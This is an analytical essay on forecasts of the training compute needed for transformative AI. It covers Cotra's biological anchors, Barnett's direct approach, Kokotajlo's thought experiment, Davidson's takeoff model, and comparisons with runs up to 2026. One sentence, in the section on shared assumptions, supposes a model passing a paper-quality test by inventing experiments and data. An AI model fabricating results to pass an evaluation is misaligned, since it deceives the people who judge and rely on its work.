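Barnett suggests choosing the slowdown by asking how long a text Chinchilla can write coherently. Someone who thinks it can write a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. For one scientific paper, this gives between 4e30 and 1.5e35 FLOP. His own central range is 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP, and he considers about 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound. All these figures are for 2022 algorithms.

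### How good is the bound?

The slowdown factor is little more than a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Liu made a rough estimate of the factor from "Human or Not?", a game in which people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens from the other side. Comparing this with an ideal judge of GPT-4's writing gives a slowdown between 5 and 14. For one paper, the bound would then be about 1e34 to 1e37 FLOP, thousands of times or more above the central case. This is weak evidence because the players were not trained judges and the game used several bots. A trained judge would presumably be faster, which would raise the bound further.

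The slowdown is also unlikely to be the same for every kind of evidence. People notice that a proof is wrong much faster than they notice that a writer uses "however" slightly too often. Suppose a paper contains a blunder that the model makes a thousand times as often as an expert. The ideal judge's running total rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9. A judge with a slowdown of 53 needs a total of 53 × ln 10, or 122, to reach odds of 10 to 1, which would take about 18 such blunders, but a real referee might reject the paper after one. The compute required therefore depends on how soon the blunders disappear, which can't be determined from the average loss.

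The calculation also needs a very accurate value for E. In the case above, the gap has to fall to 0.022, but the fitted value of E is 1.69, and Liu points out that Hoffmann and colleagues gave no margin of error for it. If even an infinitely large model of this design stayed 0.022 above the true unpredictability of human writing, no amount of compute would be enough. This could easily happen, for example because the model can read only a limited amount of preceding text. Independent measurements of that unpredictability are too imprecise to settle the matter. Liu cites one, based on compressing English text, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 in the same units, nearly 30 times the gap.

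The compute estimate also depends on the scaling law's two exponents, each of which Epoch AI gives a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering both by that much raises the estimate for one paper by about 2 OOMs if the law is adjusted to still match existing models at around 1e22 FLOP. Without that adjustment, the estimate would rise by about 6 OOMs, but that exaggerates the uncertainty because the law would no longer fit existing models.

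These problems mostly concern whether the bound is high enough, but it could also be far too high, because training a model to copy people down to their choice of words is probably not the most efficient way to make it competent. Liu estimates that if the first AGI were just a scaled-up GPT, it would cost about 200 years of global GDP, and concludes that it will almost certainly be something else. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere 2023) calls the result a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing as they have and the other assumptions holding.

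Epoch AI corrects for this in its interactive model by moving every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 1e25 FLOP, measured in OOMs. An estimate of 1e32 becomes 1e30, and one paper's estimate of 3e30 becomes about 8e28. Epoch's reason is that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if models of this general kind remain dominant. That is a judgment about how AI will develop, and the fraction doesn't come from the scaling law.

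### Converting the figures to 2020 methods

An estimate for 2022 algorithms must be raised to apply to those of 2020, which were less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from image recognition that algorithms improve by 0.4 OOMs a year. Over two years that is 0.8 OOMs, or a factor of about 6, so Barnett's central range becomes 6e30 to 6e35 FLOP and his ceiling becomes 6e40. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the rate gives factors from 3 to 35. The interactive model starts from 2023 algorithms, so its figures must be multiplied by 16 to account for three years of progress.

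Even this correction may be too large. The scaling law comes from ordinary transformers, and the experts in the hypothetical would very probably have found the balance of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. If so, the estimate already describes what 2020 methods could have achieved and needs little or no conversion. Either way, the correction is small compared with the central range, which spans 5 OOMs.

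### Imagining what a trillion times more compute could build

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asks what researchers would have built by the end of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that used 1e23 FLOP in reality, such as AlphaStar, could then have used 1e35. If researchers would have built transformative AI, the 2020 training requirement is at most 1e35 FLOP.

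One reviewer of the post thought that anyone who asks how much compute a technology needs should also ask this second question. People who ask only the first assume that the technology is a sensible use of the compute, while starting from a fixed amount makes it easier to notice better uses.

Kokotajlo described five projects:

- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain. It learns to play the 30,000 or so games in an online store, and also to predict text, images and video.
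- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model of 1e17 parameters. Thousands of "bureaucracies", each made of many calls to the model that divide up a task and combine the results, then compete over many generations.
- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a detailed virtual world. The designers start with large-brained animals, make big brains cheap to maintain and reward intelligence directly, for instance with machines that dispense food to creatures that solve puzzles.
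- **Skunkworks** designs rockets, molecular machines and other technology by testing huge numbers of variations in very accurate simulations.
- **Neuromorph** builds simulated brains from a scan of a real one, fills in the missing details at random, and searches for versions that learn.

The budgets are rough. For Neuromorph, Kokotajlo uses a neuron model that takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for a whole brain and 1e25 FLOP for a simulated year. A search through 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains takes 1e35 FLOP. Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate for evolution. In Amp(GPT-7), Kokotajlo counted each call to the model as a single token, and a reader pointed out that real calls would be much longer. At 1,000 tokens per call and 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the competition he describes would take 5e37 FLOP, 500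 times the budget. The competition would have to be much smaller, though the idea doesn't require 50,000 generations.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that transformative AI would appear in this scenario. He reasoned his way to 99%, then lowered it to allow for unknown problems and other people's disagreement. Cotra's median was roughly 1e35, so her answer would have been about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that raising her probability to even 80% would bring her median date for transformative AI forward by about ten years.

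Having several projects is important to his case. If each of the five had an independent 50% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. Even at 20% each, the chance would be 67%. But the projects can fail for the same reasons. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both assume that networks keep improving as they get much larger, and Crystal Nights and Neuromorph both require a search through designs that nobody yet knows how to describe.

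### Objections to the projects

Kokotajlo later described one way 12 OOMs might not be enough. The performance of GPT models had followed a steady trend over about 5 OOMs, but the trend could level off, as he thought it arguably had for LSTMs, an older network design. He gave about a 20% chance of this happening within the next 6 OOMs. If it did, Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail, and OmegaStar might too. He thought the other three projects depended less on the trend.

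The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned Neuromorph by applying the same arithmetic to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, for a day each, takes about 3e17 FLOP, or $3, so he asked why nobody had produced a convincing digital worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons individually, while human genes have to build billions of neurons from general rules. Shah answered that even if a worm were 100 times harder, the search would cost only $300.

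Shah expected Neuromorph to produce gibberish, because a scan leaves many details unspecified, such as how inputs reach the brain, and a search through all the possibilities would quickly use up the available compute. Kokotajlo thought the search would at least find something as good as an ordinary neural network, since those are simple and tend to work. He considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five but still gave it more than a 50% chance. That seems too high, given that he hadn't looked closely at the research on worms and had no example of the method working on any animal.

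A more general problem is that the 1e35 figure isn't tied to any particular result. The post describes in detail how OmegaStar would be trained, but not which jobs it could do afterwards. Kokotajlo conceded this in his reply to the reviewer. He had left readers to draw their own conclusions, partly to save space and partly because he was wary of publishing designs for AGI. He would otherwise have argued that AlphaStar was already superhuman at *StarCraft*, so OmegaStar should be superhuman at games in general, and that Amp(GPT-7) would combine the strengths of neural networks and conventional software. Those are reasons to expect remarkable systems, but they don't show that an AI that had mastered 30,000 video games could run a laboratory.

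He also asked critics to explain why each project would fail. Nearly everyone who voted in a poll attached to the post agreed with him, but such voters are hardly a representative sample, and he later found at least a few people who put the chance below 80%. Asking for specific objections is fair, but critics' inability to name an obstacle is weak evidence that the projects would succeed, because nobody has tried anything within many orders of magnitude of this scale.

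### From 1e35 to a median of 3e29

A 90% chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough doesn't determine the median. Kokotajlo's later median for the requirement is 3e29 FLOP, only a million times the largest training runs of 2020. If his distribution were a bell curve in OOMs with that median and 90% of the probability below 1e35 FLOP, its standard deviation would be about 4.3 OOMs.

The lower figure, 3e29 FLOP, needs a different argument because most of the projects don't fit within it. Crystal Nights would have to be 300 billion times as efficient as Cotra's estimate for evolution, and Neuromorph could run only 30,000 simulated brain-years instead of 10 billion. The main remaining option is a large network that learns from text or games, with some use of amplification.

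This is also roughly the amount at which Finnveden expected language models to get near-perfect benchmark scores. He thought such a model probably couldn't do most of the economy's work. A median of 3e29 implies even odds that some system trained with the same compute would be transformative. The difference lies in how far a model's skill at short tasks would extend to long ones, and how much more researchers could get from it by combining many calls.

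### What the methods have in common

Finnveden's extrapolation, the direct approach and Amp(GPT-7) all use models that learn to predict what people write. These methods can give an estimate for AGI only if imitating human output is enough. Benchmarks test this only for short answers. The direct approach extends it to whole papers, but a paper may take months to produce, and most of that work doesn't appear in the text.

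Barnett acknowledges that research also involves proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data. He treats all of this as part of writing a high-quality paper, since a model that reliably produces genuine results must somehow be carrying out the steps that lead to them. But a judge who only reads the paper can't always tell genuine results from invented ones. A model could pass the test by describing an experiment that never took place and inventing plausible data. A judge who repeated the experiment would catch this, but then the number of tokens in the paper would no longer measure the difficulty of the task.

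Kokotajlo's other projects don't need this assumption. OmegaStar learns partly by winning games, Skunkworks by testing designs, and the creatures in Crystal Nights by surviving. They depend instead on the assumption that success in a simulated world carries over to the real one. Including projects that rest on a different assumption makes his 90% for 1e35 more robust than language models alone would, but adds much less support for a median of 3e29.

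All three methods also assume that enough data would be available. Finnveden noted that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of text in 2020, held a little over 1e12 tokens, and thought developers could find at least ten times as much elsewhere. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the 3e30 FLOP model in the worked case would train on about 1.4e16 tokens, more than 10,000 times Common Crawl, and GPT-7 would need 1e17. Cotra defines the compute requirement assuming that data is available, so the shortage doesn't change it. But experts given the compute in 2020 would have had to get most of their training data from video, simulations or the models themselves. The scaling laws behind these estimates come from text that people wrote.

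## Combining the estimates, and where the spread comes from

Cotra's six biological estimates have medians from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. She combines them into a single distribution for her forecast by giving each estimate a probability and adding up the weighted curves. Methods that don't rely on the brain came later and are not included in her result.

### How Cotra chose the weights

She set the weights starting from the highest estimate. She first put about 90% on the evolution estimate, or something needing less compute, being right, and left the other 10% for the possibility that every estimate is too low. Next she put about 80% on the long-horizon network or something needing less, which left 10% for evolution. She then chose weights for the four lowest estimates and gave the long-horizon network the rest of the 80%.

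| Estimate | Median, FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | Higher | 10% | 100% |

She calls the long-horizon network a "naive default" that errs on the side of caution because it assumes no shortcut for learning long tasks. She gives the medium-horizon network twice the weight because she finds it quite plausible that human feedback and similar techniques could shorten a horizon of several months by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. Reaching the short range would take a reduction of 5 to 6 orders of magnitude. She still gives the short-horizon network a 20% weight, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes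 next might account for most of the training compute.

Cotra says these weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She thinks someone could defend 25% for "none of these", but she doesn't see how anyone would defend 50%. She gives 80% to the long-horizon network or something that needs less compute, but she can see how someone would say about a third.

### Ruling out amounts that companies had already used

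Some of the curves extended down to amounts of compute that companies could easily afford, such as AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP. Cotra's economic objection to the lifetime estimate was that, if that estimate were right, some company would already have trained a transformative model. The same objection applies to these amounts on every curve.

She therefore multiplied each curve by a factor that is 0 below 1e23 FLOP, 1 above 1e27, and rises linearly with the exponent in between. This left 1e24 FLOP with a quarter of its original probability, 1e25 with half and 1e26 with three quarters. She then rescaled each curve so that its probabilities again added up to 100%.

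The lifetime estimate lost about 30% of its probability this way, the short-horizon network about 10%, and the others less than 5%. Cotra describes this as almost a factor of 2 against the lifetime estimate, but losing 30% is a factor of only 1.4. If her final weights already include the loss, the lifetime estimate's weight would have been about 7% without it, rather than 5%. She therefore gives that estimate little weight mostly because of other evidence, such as how much more practice AI models need than people do.

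Davidson avoids counting this evidence twice. His simulations draw each input at random and reject combinations that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. After a rejection, he redraws the other inputs but keeps the training requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted it for this evidence.

### The combined distribution

A quick summary of the six estimates is the weighted average of their exponents:

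(5×28 + 20×31 + 10×33.5 + 30×34.5 + 15×38 + 10×41) / 90 ≈ 34.6,

or about 4e34 FLOP. Averaging the FLOP instead of the exponents would give about 1e40, because the evolution estimate is so large that a weight of 10% swamps everything else.

The median of the whole distribution is higher than 4e34, mainly because the average leaves out the 10% for "none of these". Cotra published the distribution as a chart without listing percentiles, but her description of the update is enough to estimate them. The update, centred on 1e25 FLOP, removed about a tenth of the short-horizon network estimate's probability. Since 1e25 is 6 OOMs below that estimate's median, a bell curve would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 OOMs. If the other two network estimates are equally wide, and the standard deviations are about 3 OOMs for the genome, 4 for the lifetime and 5 for evolution, the percentiles are roughly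 as follows.

| Percentile | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10th | 3e28 |
| 25th | 3e31 |
| 50th | 1e35 |
| 75th | 1e40 |
| 80th | 3e41 |

These figures are less reliable at the ends, since Cotra's lifetime and evolution curves are lopsided. There is no 90th percentile because she didn't say how much compute would be needed if all six estimates were too low. For that case, her chart includes an arbitrary curve, and her forecast assumes that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

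The 90% and 80% she started from apply to whole estimates, each covering a wide range of compute, and not to particular amounts. Half of the evolution curve and part of the long-horizon curve are above 1e41 FLOP. On the reconstruction above, the chance that 1e41 FLOP would have been enough is about 80%, and the chance for 1e38 FLOP is about two thirds.

### Why Davidson uses 1e36

Davidson starts from Cotra's distribution, but his best guess of about 1e36 is 1.4 OOMs above the 4e34 that comes from averaging the exponents. Using the median of the full distribution, about 1e35, closes 0.4 OOMs of that gap, and the 1 OOM he adds for AGI would close the rest. But he also gives 4% instead of 10% to needing more compute than evolution used, which lowers the median by about half an OOM. The result is about 3e35, half an OOM below his best guess, which is a small difference for such a rough reconstruction.

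In his best-guess scenario, he fixes the requirement at 1e36 FLOP. For his main results, he runs 10,000 simulations and draws a different requirement from the distribution for each.

### Splitting the spread into its sources

For a network estimate, the training formula can be written in exponents, so that multiplication becomes addition:

log C = log F + log H + log K + α log P.

C is the training compute, F the running cost, H the horizon and P the number of parameters. Cotra sets P to F/30 and α to about 0.8, so

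log C = 1.8 log F + log H + a constant.

If F is wrong by 1 OOM, the training compute estimate is wrong by 1.8 OOMs, because a larger model takes more compute to run and needs more data.

Horizon length shows how to measure the contribution of one input. Cotra considers values from 1 to 1e9 subjective seconds, so the exponent is somewhere between 0 and 9. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average squared distance from the middle is

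9² / 12 = 6.75.

This number is the variance, and its square root, about 2.6 OOMs, is the standard deviation.

When errors are independent, their variances add. Two errors with standard deviations of 3 and 1 OOMs combine to √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 OOMs, so the smaller one hardly matters. This rule doesn't apply to the errors in F and P, which add directly because Cotra calculates P from F.

| Source | Spread of the input | Standard deviation in training compute | Share of variance |
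|---|---|---|---|
| Brain FLOP/s | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1.8 OOMs | 10% |
| Allowance for 2020 architectures | Standard deviation of 2 OOMs | 3.6 OOMs | 40% |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 0.1 to 1,000 | 0.8 OOMs | 2% |
| Data exponent α | 0.37 to 1.39 | 1.3 OOMs | 5% |
| Horizon length | 1 to 1e9 subjective seconds | 2.6 OOMs | 21% |
| Choice of anchor | Medians from 1e28 to 1e41 | 2.7 OOMs | 22% |
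| All together | | 5.7 OOMs | 100% |

The shares are approximate, and they assume that the ranges for the brain, the FLOP per parameter and the data exponent each cover two standard deviations on either side of the middle. The exponent matters only over the 5 OOMs between existing models and one with 3e14 parameters, so an error of 0.25 in the exponent becomes an error of 1.3 OOMs. Cotra fixed the FLOP per parameter at 30, so her own distribution doesn't include the uncertainty in that row. The last row measures how far the lifetime, genome and evolution estimates are from the network estimates, given her weights. The differences among the three network estimates are already counted in the row for horizon length.

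We can check the breakdown against the size of Cotra's update, which implied a standard deviation of about 4.5 OOMs. With the horizon limited to a range of 3 OOMs, as in each of her network estimates, the remaining sources she included give a standard deviation of 4.3 OOMs.

The compute needed to run the model accounts for half of the variance in training compute, and horizon length accounts for about a fifth. Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and it has the widest spread of any single input, with a standard deviation of 2.6 OOMs. Running compute, which combines the uncertainty about the brain with the allowance for architectures, has a standard deviation of about 2.2 OOMs. But each OOM of error in running compute changes training compute by 1.8 OOMs, so it contributes a standard deviation of 4.0 OOMs.

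Most of that half comes from the allowance for 2020 architectures. The evidence for it is thin (dialysis machines, solar panels and a judgment that AlphaStar is about as sophisticated as a bee), and its standard deviation of 2 OOMs is also a judgment. If the standard deviation were 1 OOM, the allowance would account for only 14% of the variance, and the total spread would fall from 5.7 to 4.8 OOMs. The choice of anchor would then be the largest source of variance, just ahead of horizon length.

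The choice of anchor matters mainly because of the two extremes, the lifetime and evolution estimates. They have a combined weight of only 15% but produce nearly all of the variance in the last row. Without them the total would be about 5.0 OOMs, so the forecast would still be very uncertain.

### What measurement could reduce

Better evidence about a small source of uncertainty reduces the total only slightly. Knowing exactly how many FLOP/s match a human brain would lower the standard deviation from 5.7 to 5.4 OOMs. Knowing the data exponent exactly would instead lower it to 5.5. The data exponent is probably the easiest of these inputs to measure, yet Hoffmann and colleagues changed its accepted value within two years.

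Knowing the architecture allowance exactly would reduce the total spread to 4.4 OOMs, so it is the most useful thing to study. Researchers could compare many AI models with many animals on the same tasks, as the bee comparison did for one task. But the allowance is for a model with human abilities, and results from bees may not apply to humans.

Horizon length can only partly be measured. Experimenters can measure how much extra data a delayed reward requires, but the horizon for learning to run a company depends on how developers choose to train the model.

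Better biological data wouldn't settle which anchor to use. A perfect census of nematodes would improve the figure of 1e41, but it wouldn't show whether training a model resembles rerunning evolution. Two forecasters who agree on every biological number could still differ by 13 orders of magnitude if one expects AI to learn about as efficiently as a child and the other expects it to be as wasteful as natural selection.

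### Should forecasters average over the anchors?

For one person who can't decide between the anchors, a weighted mixture is the right answer. If w_i is the probability that anchor i is correct, then

P(C suffices) = sum of w_i × P(C suffices if anchor i is correct).

This is an ordinary rule of probability, but it assumes that exactly one of the possibilities is true, and the anchors don't fit that assumption very well. For example, the genome estimate can be read as describing a large network that needs only a few long training signals, which would make it a version of the long-horizon estimate.

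Cotra partly avoids the problem by defining the anchors loosely. An anchor counts as correct if some training run works with an amount of compute squarely within its range, even if the method is nothing like the one she described. But the ranges overlap so much that 1e34 FLOP is well within at least three of them. If researchers learned that the true requirement was 1e34 FLOP, they still couldn't tell which anchor had been correct, or whether 30% had been a good weight for it.

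Averaging is harder to justify when people are confident in different estimates. Suppose half of a panel is confident in the lifetime estimate and the other half in the evolution estimate. The average of the exponents is 34.5, which corresponds to an amount of compute that both halves consider unlikely. Someone planning for AI would learn more from the two separate views.

Small changes to the weights don't matter much. Moving 10 percentage points from the medium-horizon network to the short-horizon one lowers the average exponent by 0.4. But the weights Cotra considers defensible differ by more than that. In the reconstruction above, raising "none of these" from 10% to 25% moves the median from about 1e35 to 6e36 FLOP. Leaving "none of these" at 10% but putting only a third of the total weight on the long-horizon network and hypotheses that need less compute moves the median above 1e39.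 So two people could accept all of Cotra's calculations and still have medians at least 4 OOMs apart.

Other forecasters have used the weights for purposes Cotra didn't intend. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forecaster who chose his own weights warns that their exact values are "not that meaningful" and that readers should look only at the final distribution. He had adjusted the weights to allow for wars, pandemics and economic disruption, which her model leaves out. That may give him a better date for transformative AI, but such events don't change how much compute would have been enough in 2020, so his weights shouldn't be read as an estimate of the training requirement.

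Karnofsky views the method as a way to bound timelines, which makes the weights matter less. A reader can accept that a human lifetime's worth of compute is probably too little and that evolution's is probably enough, without deciding how likely each estimate in between is. But those two amounts are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and a forecaster who wants a median date still has to choose weights.

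### What depends on the figure

Davidson mainly studies takeoff, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations could do it profitably within a year if they made it a priority. He ran his simulations with Cotra's distribution, adjusted for AGI, and again with one whose median is about 1e31 FLOP.

| Result | Median requirement about 1e36 | Median requirement about 1e31 |
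|---|---|---|
| Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Same, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Same, 80th percentile | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| Length of takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Same, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Same, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

The lower requirement changes the late dates most. It moves the 10th percentile by less than three years and the 80th by 26.

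A lower requirement for AGI also shortens takeoff, because it narrows the gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation. Davidson thinks 1e27 effective FLOP would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks. The gap between that milestone and AGI is therefore less than 9 orders of magnitude if AGI takes 1e36 effective FLOP, and less than 4 if it takes 1e31.

A developer can also scale up quickly for a while by spending more to use a larger share of the world's AI chips. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that by 2030 it could grow by only 1 to 2 more. If AGI is relatively easy to train, much of this growth will still be possible when takeoff begins, and developers could cover a large part of the distance within a few years.

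His results depend on the spread around 1e36 as well as on the median. With the requirement fixed at 1e36 and everything else set to his best guess, takeoff lasts about five years, but the median over the simulations is about three. In some simulations the requirement is too low to allow a gap of 4 OOMs between the two milestones, and after he discards the impossible combinations, the median gap is 3.3 OOMs. He also allows for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens takeoff further.

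Forecasters who agree on how much compute AGI requires can still disagree about when it will arrive. Davidson's median year for AGI is 2043, while Cotra's model gives 2053 for the same distribution of compute requirements. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI systems that speed up research and economic growth before AGI arrives, and about two to faster growth in spending.

He also compared the two models at fixed requirements of 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39 FLOP. Cotra's model predicts transformative AI in 2043, 2050 and 2062, and his own predicts full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050. Each extra order of magnitude delays the date by about three years in her model and two in his. His figure would be larger if he hadn't also widened the gap between partial and full automation at higher requirements, which means that less capable systems start to speed up research earlier.

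At these rates, the standard deviation of 5.7 OOMs corresponds to roughly 18 years in Cotra's model and 11 in Davidson's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress (30% a year instead of 200%). That error adds up to about 0.36 OOMs a year, or 3.6 OOMs after a decade, which is less than the uncertainty in the training requirement.

The training requirement also determines how many AGIs a developer could run, because the computers used for training become available afterwards. Suppose a training run of 1e36 FLOP lasts 1e7 seconds, or about four months. The computers must therefore perform 1e29 FLOP/s. If one AGI runs on 1e16 FLOP/s, as Davidson assumes, they could run 1e13 AGIs, matching his estimate of about 10 trillion. The computers needed for a 1e28 FLOP training run of the same length could run only 100,000. Davidson thinks that if the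 requirement is below 1e28 FLOP, there may be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

Developers could use such a large surplus of running compute to make up for less training, so 1e36 looks too high as a forecast for the training run that leads to full automation. When Davidson includes this possibility, his best-guess date moves about five years earlier.

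## Comparing the figure with real training runs, in 2020 and since

The largest published training runs by 2020 were GPT-3, at about 3e23 FLOP, and AlphaStar, at about 1e23. Cotra guessed that some company had already trained an unpublished model with 2 to 8 times as much compute as AlphaStar, for $2 million to $8 million, which implies about 1e17 FLOP per dollar. Rose Hadshar quotes this guess in a comparison of Cotra's forecasts with those from a tournament.

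A price of $1 per 1e17 FLOP is optimistic. A V100 chip cost about $1 an hour to rent and could perform 5e13 FLOP/s, so an hour of constant use would give 1.8e17 FLOP. But chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. To reach that price, a developer had to keep them busy more than half the time or pay less than the public rental price. Cotra thought large companies paid between a third and a half of the public price.

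### The gap in 2020

The table compares the two runs with the estimates from earlier sections. World output is about $100 trillion a year.

| Training run or estimate | FLOP | OOMs above AlphaStar | OOMs above GPT-3 | Cost at 1e17 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 1e23 | 0 | | $1 million |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 0.5 | 0 | $3 million |
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5 | 4.5 | $100 billion |
| Kokotajlo's median | 3e29 | 6.5 | 6 | $3 trillion |
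| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 8 | 7.5 | $100 trillion |
| Barnett's central range | 6e30 to 6e35 | 7.8 to 12.8 | 7.3 to 12.3 | $60 trillion to 60,000 years of world output |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10.5 | 10 | 300 years of world output |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 11.5 | 11 | 3,000 years |
| Cotra's combined median | 1e35 | 12 | 11.5 | 10,000 years |
| Davidson's median | 1e36 | 13 | 12.5 | 100,000 years |
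| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 15 | 14.5 | 10 million years |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 18 | 17.5 | 10 billion years |

The costs only convey scale, since nobody could have bought that many chips at any price. The Fugaku supercomputer could have done the computation used to train GPT-3 in about nine days, but it would have needed about 800,000 years to do 1e31 FLOP.

The 2020 runs therefore provide almost no evidence about how much compute would have sufficed. About 3e23 FLOP did not produce AGI, but every forecaster already believed that it wouldn't.

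### Putting a later run in 2020 terms

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model it released in 2025. That is about 1,700 times the compute used to train GPT-3, or growth of 4.4 times a year. In raw FLOP, Grok 4's training run is still 1.3 OOMs below the lifetime estimate, which is the lowest estimate in the table.

A fair comparison also has to give Grok 4 credit for five years of better algorithms. If algorithmic progress makes each FLOP m times as useful every year, then

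compute in 2020 terms = physical compute × m^years.

For example, if m = 3, five years of progress amount to a factor of 3^5 = 243, so Grok 4's training run is equivalent to 5e26 × 243 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. The result depends heavily on m, and published estimates of m differ widely.

Cotra's rate, about 1.3, comes mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the network from 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over the period, the compute needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7 times a year.

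She assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but nobody can yet measure how much compute a transformative model needs, so they have to work on substitutes such as language models. Halving the compute required might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, or gains of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. She wrote that she had done very little research on this and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model.

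Epoch AI's mid-decade figure is about 3. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) give about 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

| Source of m | m | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms, FLOP | OOMs below Cotra's median of 1e35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1 | 1 | 5e26 | 8.3 |
| Cotra | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2e27 | 7.7 |
| Hernandez and Brown, without Cotra's adjustment | 1.7 | 13 | 7e27 | 7.2 |
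| Epoch AI | 3 | 243 | 1e29 | 5.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 | 7,800 | 4e30 | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 50 | 3e8 | 2e35 | Already above it |

The same training run could therefore be equivalent to anything from 5e26 to 2e35 FLOP in 2020 terms. The range is this wide partly because a small error in the yearly rate m compounds. Doubling m from 3 to 6 raises the five-year gain by a factor of 32. The calculation also assumes that one multiplier applies to every ability, which is doubtful.

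### Why Cotra's rate was too low

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames the choice of benchmark. By 2019, matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Training a frontier model is a hard task with much more room for improvement. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

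Cotra's caution also contributed to the difference between her rate and Epoch AI's. Over five years, her rate of 1.3 times a year adds up to 0.6 OOMs. Her unadjusted rate of 1.7 times a year would give 1.1 OOMs, and Epoch AI's rate of 3 times a year gives 2.4 OOMs. Her adjustment therefore explains just under a third of the difference, and the benchmark explains the rest.

She also capped total algorithmic improvement by 2100 at 2 OOMs for the lifetime and short-horizon estimates, 3 for the genome and medium-horizon estimates, 4 for long horizons and 5 for evolution. She reasoned that a lower compute requirement leaves less room for improvement. But at a gain of 3 times a year, algorithms improve by 2 OOMs in a little over four years. If that rate applied to transformative models, algorithms had already reached the short-horizon limit by 2025.

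Her limits may have been far too strict. Or, as she feared when she lowered the rate, much of the measured progress may be specific to the benchmarks and wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model. In that case, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to less compute with 2020 methods than the table suggests.

Other forecasters did not do clearly better with two more years of evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 people with strong forecasting records and 89 experts predicted, among other things, chip prices, spending on training and progress in image recognition. Hadshar notes that some of the predictions already looked inaccurate in 2023. With Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, her model gives a 35% chance that enough compute is available by 2070 if it uses the inputs of the forecasters with strong records, and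 about 46% by 2050 if it uses her own.

### Compute and algorithms in 2026

If the largest runs kept growing 4.4 times a year, a run in 2026 would use about 2e27 FLOP. With 2020 methods, the equivalent would be 1e28 FLOP if m = 1.3, 1.6e30 if m = 3 and 1e32 if m = 6.

Spending on compute is consistent with growth of this kind. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any single training run, because most of it pays for other things, such as experiments and serving customers. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute, while GPT-4.5, one of its largest models, cost an estimated $400 million to train.

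In November 2026, OpenAI published new evidence on how well models learn to predict text. It reported the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes this loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

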